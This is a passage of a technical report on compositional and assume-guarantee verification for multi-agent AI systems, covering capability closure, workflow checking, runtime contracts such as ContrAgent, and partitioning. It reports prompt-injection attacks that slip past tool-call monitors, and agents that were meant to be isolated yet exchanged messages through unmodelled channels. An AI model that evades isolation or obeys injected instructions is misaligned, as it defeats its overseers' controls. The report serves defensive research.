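A proof also depends on the model including every channel between agents. If two agents can both write to a shared folder that the model omits, both premises can hold for the modelled agents while the real pair breaks the property. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Alphabet refinement adds interface actions when a violation turns out to be spurious, but it cannot add a missing channel because it chooses only from actions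 already in the model. The omission also produces no spurious violation to trigger refinement.

### Two harmless agents

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone. A capability is anything a system can do, and a rule specifies that certain capabilities jointly enable others. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that the rules eventually produce from it. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

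The proof is an example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together enable f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't use the rule, so it is safe, but a team of the two gets f. For instance, u₁ could be sending email outside a company, u₂ reading its customer records, and f sending those records outside.

A pairwise graph cannot represent this danger, because an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. If the pair can reach f along the arrows, the path starts at either u₁ or u₂, so in the graph one of the agents can reach f alone. The graph therefore either wrongly marks a harmless agent as dangerous or misses the harmful team. Spera acknowledges that adding an artificial node for "u₁ and u₂" would fix this.

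Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks and found a rule with several preconditions in 42.6% of them. This figure measures how often tools depend on each other jointly, but it is weak evidence of how often the result is dangerous.

Spera claims that an AI agent architecture that validates components individually and then composes them has no formal guarantee for the whole. Spera doesn't claim to have discovered the underlying phenomenon, which security researchers have studied for decades in cases where users combine harmless permissions into a harmful one.

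That is correct if "validates" means examining each agent by itself, but an assume-guarantee proof requires more. The triple ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ covers every system that contains M₁. It is false for the email agent because some partner could hand over the customer records, so the agent is safe only under the assumption that none does. If the second agent passes records on, premise 2 fails and the rule correctly rejects the pair. If the second agent can only pass on totals, both premises hold and the pair is safe. The two "safe" verdicts in the theorem rest on the unstated assumption that the partner supplies nothing.

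Spera also argues that assume-guarantee reasoning checks a fixed composition against a property stated in advance, while the closure contains everything that a growing set of capabilities can reach. The closure therefore has an advantage for agents that acquire new tools as they run, but this does not make the theorem apply to contracts.

### Capabilities that only add up

Within Spera's model, the unsafe pair is also easy to find. An algorithm pools all the agents' capabilities, computes the pool's closure, and checks it for anything forbidden. To compute the closure, it gives each rule a counter that starts at the rule's number of preconditions. Whenever the pool gains a capability, the algorithm lowers the counter of each rule that needs it by one. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's results to the pool.

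The check takes O(n + mk) steps for *n* capabilities and *m* rules with at most *k* preconditions each. A system with 200 capabilities and 1,000 rules of up to three preconditions takes about 3,200 steps. Because the pool of capabilities only grows, the order in which the agents act doesn't change the final pool. The checker therefore follows one set instead of every combination, which avoids state explosion.

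If the pooled capabilities are safe, every smaller team is also safe, because removing capabilities can't make new ones reachable. An unsafe pool shows only that the agents could reach the forbidden capability if they shared everything. They may never do so, which means the violation can be spurious. Many useful teams will fail this test, because office assistants typically need to read records and send email. A contract that specifies what each agent passes on can separate the harmful teams from the harmless ones.

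After an unsafe result, the developer may want to know which teams are still acceptable. Ten agents can form 1,013 teams of two or more, and twenty can form 1,048,555. At 3,200 steps per team, checking every team that twenty agents can form takes about 3.4 billion steps, which is still practical. Forty agents can form about a trillion teams.

Spera's shortcut lists the minimal unsafe sets once, meaning those that become safe if any one capability is removed. A team is unsafe exactly when its pool contains a set on the list. The list can be long. Suppose a forbidden result needs ten intermediate results, and either of two tools supplies each one. Describing this takes only 21 rules, but there are 1,024 minimal combinations of tools. With twenty intermediate results, there are over a million.

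Some of the paper's other theorems are wrong. It claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete. Checking a set of *b* capabilities takes only *b* + 1 closures, one for the whole set and one with each capability left out, so the claim would imply P = NP. The paper also claims that extra capabilities bring diminishing returns, but in its own example u₁ and u₂ add one capability each on their own and three together. The central theorem doesn't depend on either claim.

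The closure is no longer enough when agents can block or change one another. Suppose a payment agent is safe only when a reviewer agent can veto its payments. A safe pool can then contain an unsafe smaller team, so each of the 1,013 teams needs its own check. Each check also becomes harder because the order of payment and review matters, so the checker has to track which capabilities are available at each moment. If 200 capabilities can all switch on and off, there are up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰, and the problem is ordinary model checking again. Language-model agents are often in this harder case, since one agent's message can change what another does next.

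### Checking a workflow before it runs

A more modest approach is to check the diagram of which agent does what. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) compares ten commercial and open platforms for building agent systems. Nine check agents at run time, but none of the ten checks all three of the paper's criteria before a workflow runs: whether connected agents exchange compatible data, whether each agent behaves as expected, and whether the agents coordinate properly.

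Their own tool represents a workflow with six kinds of element:

- agent roles, such as a content moderator
- state variables that a role keeps, such as an account's trust score
- typed messages, such as an observation, a plan or an enforcement decision
- behavioural blocks, which are reusable operations such as assessing, planning or enforcing
- edges, which show whose output feeds whom
- guards, which are conditions for a block to run, for example that an account may post only if it is not banned

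The edges cannot form a cycle. Feedback goes through the state variables instead, so a ban takes effect on the next pass through the workflow.

Twelve rules apply to this structure. One requires several sources of evidence to merge into a single observation before anything changes, because otherwise one post could lower an account's trust score twice. Another sends every strong action, such as a ban, through a single decision point. A third requires each connection to carry a type of message that the receiving block accepts. A fourth keeps appeals reachable after a penalty, because a banned user who can't write on any page can't appeal if appeals happen on a page.

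Flandre and colleagues drew three workflows, for moderating accounts on a social platform, reviewing Wikipedia edits, and settling Wikipedia edit wars. From these they made 48 test cases, 24 correct and 24 with one to three deliberate flaws. They also made 168 variants that keep the logic but rearrange the structure, for instance by splitting one agent's job between two. The tool found every expected violation in both sets, with no false alarms among the 48 test cases.

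Flandre and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than it looks. They planted flaws that break the program's twelve rules, so the test shows that the program applies those rules correctly. It can't show what share of real design flaws the rules would catch, and no collection of real flawed workflows exists to measure that.

The check takes little computation because it inspects connections without exploring the agents' joint states, but it relies on each block working as labeled. A rule can require a safety gate before a ban, but the tool does not check whether the language model behind the gate would refuse a malicious request. In assume-guarantee terms, the tool checks that every assumption has a component responsible for meeting it, but not that the component meets it.

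To show the need for this, Flandre and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,642 execution traces that attributes 44.2% of failures to poor system design, 32.3% to poor alignment between agents, and 23.5% to missing or faulty verification. These figures come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven frameworks and 14 kinds of failure. Flandre and colleagues instead credit an earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, whose abstract reports five systems, just over 150 tasks and 18 kinds of failure.

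The percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often agent systems fail. A language model assigned most of the labels, with an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 era, which are now several generations old, so the proportions may well have changed.

The study also covers only one kind of architecture, in which all the agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the study's 2025 list of failures with the failures of agents that keep private state and act for different people. Some of these agents' failures are not on the 2025 list, and some failures on the list, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own record. Rules drawn from one architecture's failures may therefore miss those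 of another.

### Contracts for agents

Several other groups have proposed contracts for language-model agents. Most of these proposals check the agent's behaviour while it runs. Any proofs concern the contracts themselves, not the agent.

The most developed example is ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues. It checks the agent's tool calls, not its text, with a fixed set of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent is calling the refund tool or whether the amount is at most $42. A contract combines these tests in temporal logic, and each formula is turned into a small automaton that takes the test results as input. The assumption covers what the agent doesn't control, including tool results, permissions and other agents' actions, and the guarantee covers the agent's own conduct. One guarantee in the paper requires approval before any refund and caps the refund at $42. If the agent has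 approval but tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before it executes.

Before deployment, a program checks that some agent could satisfy each contract, that some environment could satisfy its assumption, and that all the contracts can hold at once. These checks don't show that the actual agent will comply. ContrAgent enforces compliance by refusing calls, so like the TaxiNet monitor it needs no proof about the network. Refusing calls can't enforce a liveness property such as "a confirmation eventually follows each refund", so ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation never comes.

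Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service tasks in seven domains, where a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these are the averages:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
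| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98% because its verdict doesn't depend on the model. Two of the paper's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's software, so an independent replication would be useful. The procedures also suit the method because they consist of explicit conditions that a program can test.

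Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, is a harder case. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models, using contracts written without knowledge of the attacks, and the attackers' success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these put the attacker's text into the agent's reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with arguments that were legitimate in themselves. The automata are small because they monitor so little of what the agent does, and these attacks happen outside the part they monitor.

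ContrAgent checks each contract separately. Xiao and colleagues describe their formulation as a first step toward composing agents' contracts, but they do not derive a property of a whole team from its members' contracts.

Other proposals use the word "contract" more loosely. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines it as a list of the inputs an agent requires and the outputs it must produce. A program can check that the reviewing agent has delivered a review log, but not that the review is good. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a contract sets a budget and a standard of quality, and a violation automatically terminates the agent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks messages between negotiating agents against fixed conditions as they are sent. It explicitly gives up formal completeness to make the checks fast enough for live systems.

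*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to agents. Each agent has an obligation, written as a safety formula, and may rely on all the others to meet theirs. This reasoning is circular, but in a way that can be sound for safety properties. A shield then restricts each agent to permitted actions. These agents learn by trial and error and choose from a known set of actions. Each obligation mentions only a declared list of facts about its own agent, and free text has no such list.

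## Designs and decompositions that keep interactions simple

When agents exchange free text, a verifier cannot list everything an assumption would have to cover. One response is to change the system so that less passes between components, as aircraft makers routinely do.

### Enforced separation

On older aircraft, each function had its own computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system, but it could not stop that system from calculating or communicating. On modern aircraft, many critical functions share processors and networks, so a fault in one could spread to the others. Rushby describes partitioning, which protects the functions from each other as if each still had its own hardware.

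On a shared processor, a small core program called a separation kernel stops each function from writing into another's memory, monopolising the processor or corrupting its state. On a shared network, extra components between each computer and the wiring limit when or how fast it can transmit, so that a faulty computer can't flood the network. These protections can also fail, which makes them hard to design, but Rushby reported in 2011 that both kinds were available off the shelf. Engineers then specify which software runs in which partition and which partitions may communicate. For a modern aircraft, this configuration takes up many megabytes.

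Partitioning alone is enough for some properties about the absence of information flow, such as "nothing passes from the secret partition to the unclassified one". Most properties also depend on what the software computes. For example, many secure systems release secret data after a program called a sanitizer removes the sensitive parts. Partitioning ensures that no data can bypass the sanitizer, but someone still has to show that the sanitizer works correctly.

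Partitioning closes unknown channels, but designers still need assumptions about the permitted ones. Rushby notes that because each component's environment consists of the other components, the designer of each one seems to have to consider all the others, which would defeat the purpose of building from components. If two teams work in ignorance of each other, one team's assumptions will match the other's guarantees only through luck or unusual foresight. The US aviation regulator certifies only whole aircraft and engines because it has to consider how components interact in a specific system.

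Rushby discusses two ways to reduce the foresight designers need. A designer can prove a component correct in an idealised environment and later show that the real neighbouring component behaves like that environment. Alternatively, a tool can calculate the weakest assumption under which the component is correct, and whoever builds the neighbour can use it as a target.

### Choosing where to cut

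The modules that designers choose may not be the best components for a proof, and a system translated into a model checker's language often has no visible modules left. In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, Nam and Alur let a program choose how to split the system into components.

One method for splitting a system into components treats it as a set of yes-or-no variables, each with a rule for updating it. For every variable *x*, the method forms a group that contains *x* and all the variables whose update depends on *x*. If a split separates the members of a group, the components have to share *x*. An existing partitioning program then looks for a split that breaks few groups and keeps the components about the same size. Sharing fewer variables helps because an assumption has to cover every combination of their values. Five shared variables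 have 32 combinations, and 25 have more than 33 million.

Nam and Alur then learned an assumption for each component with L\*, and compared the result with NuSMV, a symbolic model checker that examined the whole system. Each run had a limit of two hours. These are six of their 14 examples:

| Model | Variables | Components | Proof by parts | Whole-system check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple4 | 94 | 4 | 0.7 s | out of time |
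| guidance2 | 122 | 4 | 6.6 s | out of time |
| msi2 | 57 | 2 | 1.8 s | 3,324 s |
| robot1 | 92 | 2 | 283 s | 654 s |
| syncarb4 | 21 | 2 | 332 s | 0.1 s |
| barrel2 | 60 | 2 | out of time | 4,886 s |

The proof by parts did better on ten of the 14 cases. Four of those ten are versions of an artificial model for which Nam and Alur knew that small assumptions existed. When it did worse, the difference was large. In syncarb4, for example, the components share all 21 variables and each assumption needed 131 states.

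The results also show that the number of shared variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Splitting simple4 into four components instead of two raised the shared variables from 5 to 37, yet the time fell from 1,526 seconds to 0.7. Every assumption had two states in both splits, and each component in the four-way split had fewer variables of its own. For one property of the guidance model, the proof took 357 seconds with an earlier manual split that shared 46 variables, but ran out of time with an automatic split that shared only 15. The newer tool also used a different proof rule, so the split may not be the whole cause. As with the stored word, how much one component relies on another's state matters more than how many variables they share.

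Nam and Alur found no way to predict the best number of components and advise experimenting. More components helped on simple4 and guidance2, but robot1 took 283 seconds with two components and produced too many assumption states with three or four.

In 2024, Ian Dardik, April Porter and Eunsuk Kang presented recomposition, a technique that splits a system into small pieces and then regroups them into components that are easier to verify. Since there are many possible groupings, their tool picks a few promising ones and tries them in parallel.

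### One invariant for each component

A protocol that has to work for any number of participants describes infinitely many systems, and a checker that searches states can cover only some of them. Verifiers can instead look for an inductive invariant, a statement that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the safety property. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) look for a separate invariant for each component.

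Their running example is a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol for saving a transaction in several databases. Each database that can save the transaction reports to a manager that it is prepared. If all are prepared, the manager tells them to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to abort. A database that has not yet reported may also abort on its own. The property to verify is that no database commits if another aborts.

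This property is true, but it is not an inductive invariant. Suppose the manager has recorded every database as prepared, one database has aborted, and none has committed. The property holds in this state, but the manager can then tell a second database to commit, which violates it. The protocol never reaches such a state, but the invariant still has to rule it out. One way is to add the condition that, until the manager decides, every database it has recorded as prepared really is prepared. Large protocols need many such conditions, and each may involve several components.

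Dardik and Kang make the databases one component and the manager another, and write an assumption with two parts:

- If the manager has told any database to commit, every database has reported that it is prepared.
- If the manager has told any database to abort, it has told none to commit.

The databases are safe under this assumption, and the manager satisfies it, so the basic rule from the start of the report applies. Each component now needs only an invariant that its own steps preserve. Together, these local invariants form an inductive invariant for the whole system. The assumption stays two lines long however many databases take part, because it is a formula rather than a state machine with a state for each case.

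They tested the method with Endive, a program that searches for inductive invariants, on the full protocol, in which the network can delay, drop or reorder messages. Endive took 34.8 seconds for the whole protocol. When the protocol was split into three components, it took 15.4 seconds for the databases, 30.4 for the network and 6.1 for the manager. The three searches take 30.4 seconds in parallel, 13% less than the single search, and 52 seconds one after another, 49% more. The split left most of the difficulty in the network component.

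Their other test was a protocol used at the database company MongoDB, in which servers elect a leader and copy its log of client requests. Endive failed on the whole protocol. When the protocol was split into three components, Endive found an invariant for the smallest in 19.8 seconds but failed on the other two, so Dardik and Kang wrote those invariants by hand. They also wrote one for the whole protocol. The machine-checked proof for the whole protocol has 1,686 steps, while the three component proofs have 61, 123 and 188, or 372 in total.

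That reduction is better evidence for the method than the timings, although it comes from one protocol and the same two people wrote both versions. Dardik and Kang also chose every split and wrote every assumption by hand, and the reported times exclude that work. One of the assumptions states that each election term has at most one leader, which the election component guarantees and the log component relies on. A designer could therefore replace the election scheme without changing the log, provided the new scheme gives the same guarantee.

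### Contracts before components

Dardik and Kang divided existing protocols, whereas in contract-based design engineers write the contracts first and then build or buy components to fit them. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) sets out the mathematics of these contracts.

They represent a contract as a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of behaviours. A component implements the contract if, in every environment that satisfies A, the combined behaviour lies in G. What happens when A fails doesn't matter, so by convention G also includes every behaviour outside A. Two contracts compose as follows, where ¬ means "everything except":

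C₁ ‖ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The combined assumption is that both assumptions hold, but the term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) removes any part that those guarantees already ensure.

Suppose a car's perception unit has the contract "if visibility is at least 50 m, the distance error is at most 2 m", and its controller has the contract "if the distance error is at most 3 m, the car stays at least 5 m behind the one ahead". When visibility is at least 50 m, the perception unit's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption, so the combined contract doesn't need to include that assumption. The combined system then guarantees the 5 m gap whenever visibility is at least 50 m. The distance error links the two contracts but doesn't appear in the combined one, so users of the combined system can ignore it.

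Several other operations follow the same pattern:

- **Refinement.** One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Composition preserves refinement, so a supplier can substitute a component with a refined contract and the system-level contract still holds.
- **Merging.** Separate teams can specify different aspects of the same component, such as its function and its timing. Merging produces one contract that assumes what both teams assume and guarantees what both guarantee.
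- **Quotient.** Given a contract for the whole system and one for the parts that already exist, the quotient is the contract for the missing part.

If the controller exists but the perception unit does not, the quotient requires a distance error of at most 3 m whenever visibility is at least 50 m, provided the controller meets its own contract. This is looser than the 2 m in the example, so a supplier could offer a less accurate unit. The tool Pacti, which Incer helped to develop, computes operations of this kind for contracts written as linear inequalities. Linear inequalities suit quantities such as distance, power and time, but can't express most statements about the content of messages.

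The algebra doesn't establish whether the contracts hold in the real world, and it doesn't supply the initial ones. Incer and colleagues note that practitioners consistently rank writing specifications among the hardest parts of system design.

### Hiding what a component does not need

Filippidis and Murray (2018), in *Layering Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, automate more of this. An engineer writes a specification for the whole system and states which variables belong to which component. Their algorithm generates the component contracts and finds which variables each component does not need.

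Their main example has three components: an aircraft's autopilot, its landing gear and the gear doors. The overall specification requires the doors to be open unless the gear is retracted, and closed whenever the aircraft flies above a threshold speed. The gear must be fully extended at low altitude and when landing, and retracted with the doors closed when cruising. The autopilot must always be able to enter both landing and cruise mode again.

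An engineer might write the contract "whenever the autopilot commands the doors to open and the gear to extend, they do so". The doors can't satisfy it, because the autopilot could command this while the aircraft is flying too fast for them to open. The algorithm avoids such mistakes by accepting a contract only if some implementation could satisfy it. It also orders the obligations so that no two components wait for each other, which avoids the circularity that makes liveness proofs unsound.

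To hide a variable, the algorithm replaces each condition that mentions it with the weaker condition that some value of the variable satisfies the original. The component must then work for every value consistent with what it can observe. If it does, the algorithm removes the variable from the component's contract.

To reach cruise mode, the autopilot needs the position of the doors but not that of the gear, because the overall specification allows closed doors only when the gear is up. Neither the gear nor the doors need the airspeed. For landing, the algorithm at first gave the gear both the airspeed and the flight mode, which only the doors should have needed. After Filippidis and Murray narrowed the situations that the gear's contract had to cover, the algorithm no longer gave the gear either variable.

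The set of shared variables can therefore change with the current goal, and the autopilot switches between the two arrangements. This requires sharing less at any one time than a fixed interface, which would have to include everything that any goal needs. Switching also adds a step to the proof, because the components may switch at different moments. A component that lacks information during the change waits, and its specification has to allow that.

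The contracts also have to be short enough for people to read. In another example, a robot requests a parking spot at a charging station. The algorithm first produced the condition for correct operation as a diagram satisfied by 3.9 million combinations of values. A second program rewrote it in a few lines, as allowed ranges for each variable and five alternative cases.

Filippidis and Murray's method applies to systems whose variables have finite ranges and whose components mostly take turns acting. They also restrict liveness requirements to a certain pattern so that implementing a contract stays computationally feasible. A person still has to supply the overall specification, since no algorithm can determine what the system is for.

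### Failure rates and repairs

Contracts of this kind are either kept or broken, but real components fail at some rate. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke, 2012) extends the basic rule to components whose steps have probabilities. The specification is also a probabilistic machine, and the system conforms if the specification can match each of the system's steps and their probabilities.

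The tool finds the assumption with the loop Bobaru and colleagues used, which merges M₂'s states and splits them again when a violation turns out to be spurious. In a probabilistic system, a single run is not always enough to demonstrate a violation, so the checker returns a tree of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The loop needs at most |M₂| − 1 rounds of splitting, since by then no states remain merged.

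They compared the method with a check of the whole system, with limits of two hours and 2 GB of memory. For each model, this is the better of the results from splitting the system in two and from separating one component at a time:

| Model | States of the whole system | Proof by parts | Whole-system check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover arbiter, 3 users | about 16,000 | 2.6 s | 194 s |
| Rover arbiter, 5 users | about 841,000 | 258 s | out of memory |
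| Sensor network, 2 sensors | 7,860 | 80 s | about 4,700 s |
| Sensor network, 3 sensors | about 78,000 | about 7,200 s | out of memory |
| Client-server, 7 clients, one can fail | 186 | 38 s | 0.8 s |
| Client-server, 4 clients, all can fail | 960 | out of time | about 1,800 s |

The arbiter is the Mars rover model that gave the non-probabilistic method its clearest success, with random failures added. With five users, no assumption needed more than 16 states. The method also succeeds on the sensor network, so it is less likely to suit only arbiters. It fails on the client-server models because, as seen earlier, a component can have more states on its own than the whole system has. With seven clients, M₂ has 3,645 states when nothing restrains it, while the whole system has 186. As in the earlier experiments, the reported times exclude the search for the best order of the components.

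When a proof fails because the system is wrong, the method in *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* changes M₂ until the proof succeeds. In one example, M₂ reads a password of at least four digits and sends it to M₁, which "encrypts" it by doubling the number and sends it back. The property requires the result to differ from the original and not to overflow. The check finds that a password of 2⁶³ doubles to 2⁶⁴, which is too large. The tool derives a condition that excludes this run, that the password is below 2⁶³, and adds it to M₂. In the next round, the proof succeeds.

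Most of the test examples, which modelled communication protocols, needed two to five rounds. The procedure always ends by confirming the original program if it is correct. If the program is faulty, each round removes a bad behaviour, but the procedure may never end because there may always be another. The repaired program also satisfies only the property that someone wrote down. A limit on password length prevents the overflow but also turns away users who choose longer passwords, which may or may not be acceptable.

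### What carries over to trained components

Partitioning transfers most directly to AI systems, because it restricts connections and doesn't depend on how components work inside. If an agent has no route to a mail server, it can't send email, whatever it learned in training. The guarantee depends on enforcing these restrictions, and the supposedly isolated agents that METR investigated found a way to exchange messages. Most useful agents also need some route to the outside, so the system again needs a sanitizer. If another language model does the filtering, its behaviour is as hard to prove as the agent's.

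In Filippidis and Murray's contracts, a hidden variable is one that a component doesn't need. With a trained component, a developer can go further and withhold that information, which guarantees that the component doesn't depend on it. For example, if an agent approves refunds according to the price and date of an order and never receives the customer's message, an attacker can't use that message to give it instructions. This works only for information that arrives separately. A camera image combines the lighting with the aircraft's position, so a developer can't withhold one and keep the other.

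Automatic splitting and local invariants need a written rule for how each variable changes. The software around a model has such rules, so these methods could reasonably be applied to a protocol that decides which agent may approve a payment. A neural network also has exact rules, but they are badly suited to splitting. In a common design, each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Dividing the units within each layer would therefore separate almost every group that Nam and Alur's method forms, and splitting the network between two layers would make a whole layer's outputs the interface.

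A contract can specify what a trained component has to achieve. The quotient in the car example gives the perception unit an exact target, much as the derived assumption did for TaxiNet. A circuit designer can build a component from its contract and then prove that it complies, but training towards a contract produces a network that usually complies, and developers rely on testing to estimate how often. The probabilistic method depends on the same tests for its failure rates.

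A network can't be repaired directly by adding a condition, because no line of code corresponds to one behaviour. A developer can place the condition outside the network, as ContrAgent does when it refuses a refund above the limit. Finding such conditions automatically, as in the password example, would need a model of what the agent might do, which a verifier lacks for a language model.

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, includes a proposal to build systems up from small verified parts. Each part's contract exists before the part does, so there is no need to discover an assumption about a finished component. But the parts must be small enough to verify, and none of these methods can assemble a large trained network from such parts. The proposal is easier to follow if the trained model writes ordinary programs and only those programs go into the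 system, because a checker can split, prove and repair them like any others.
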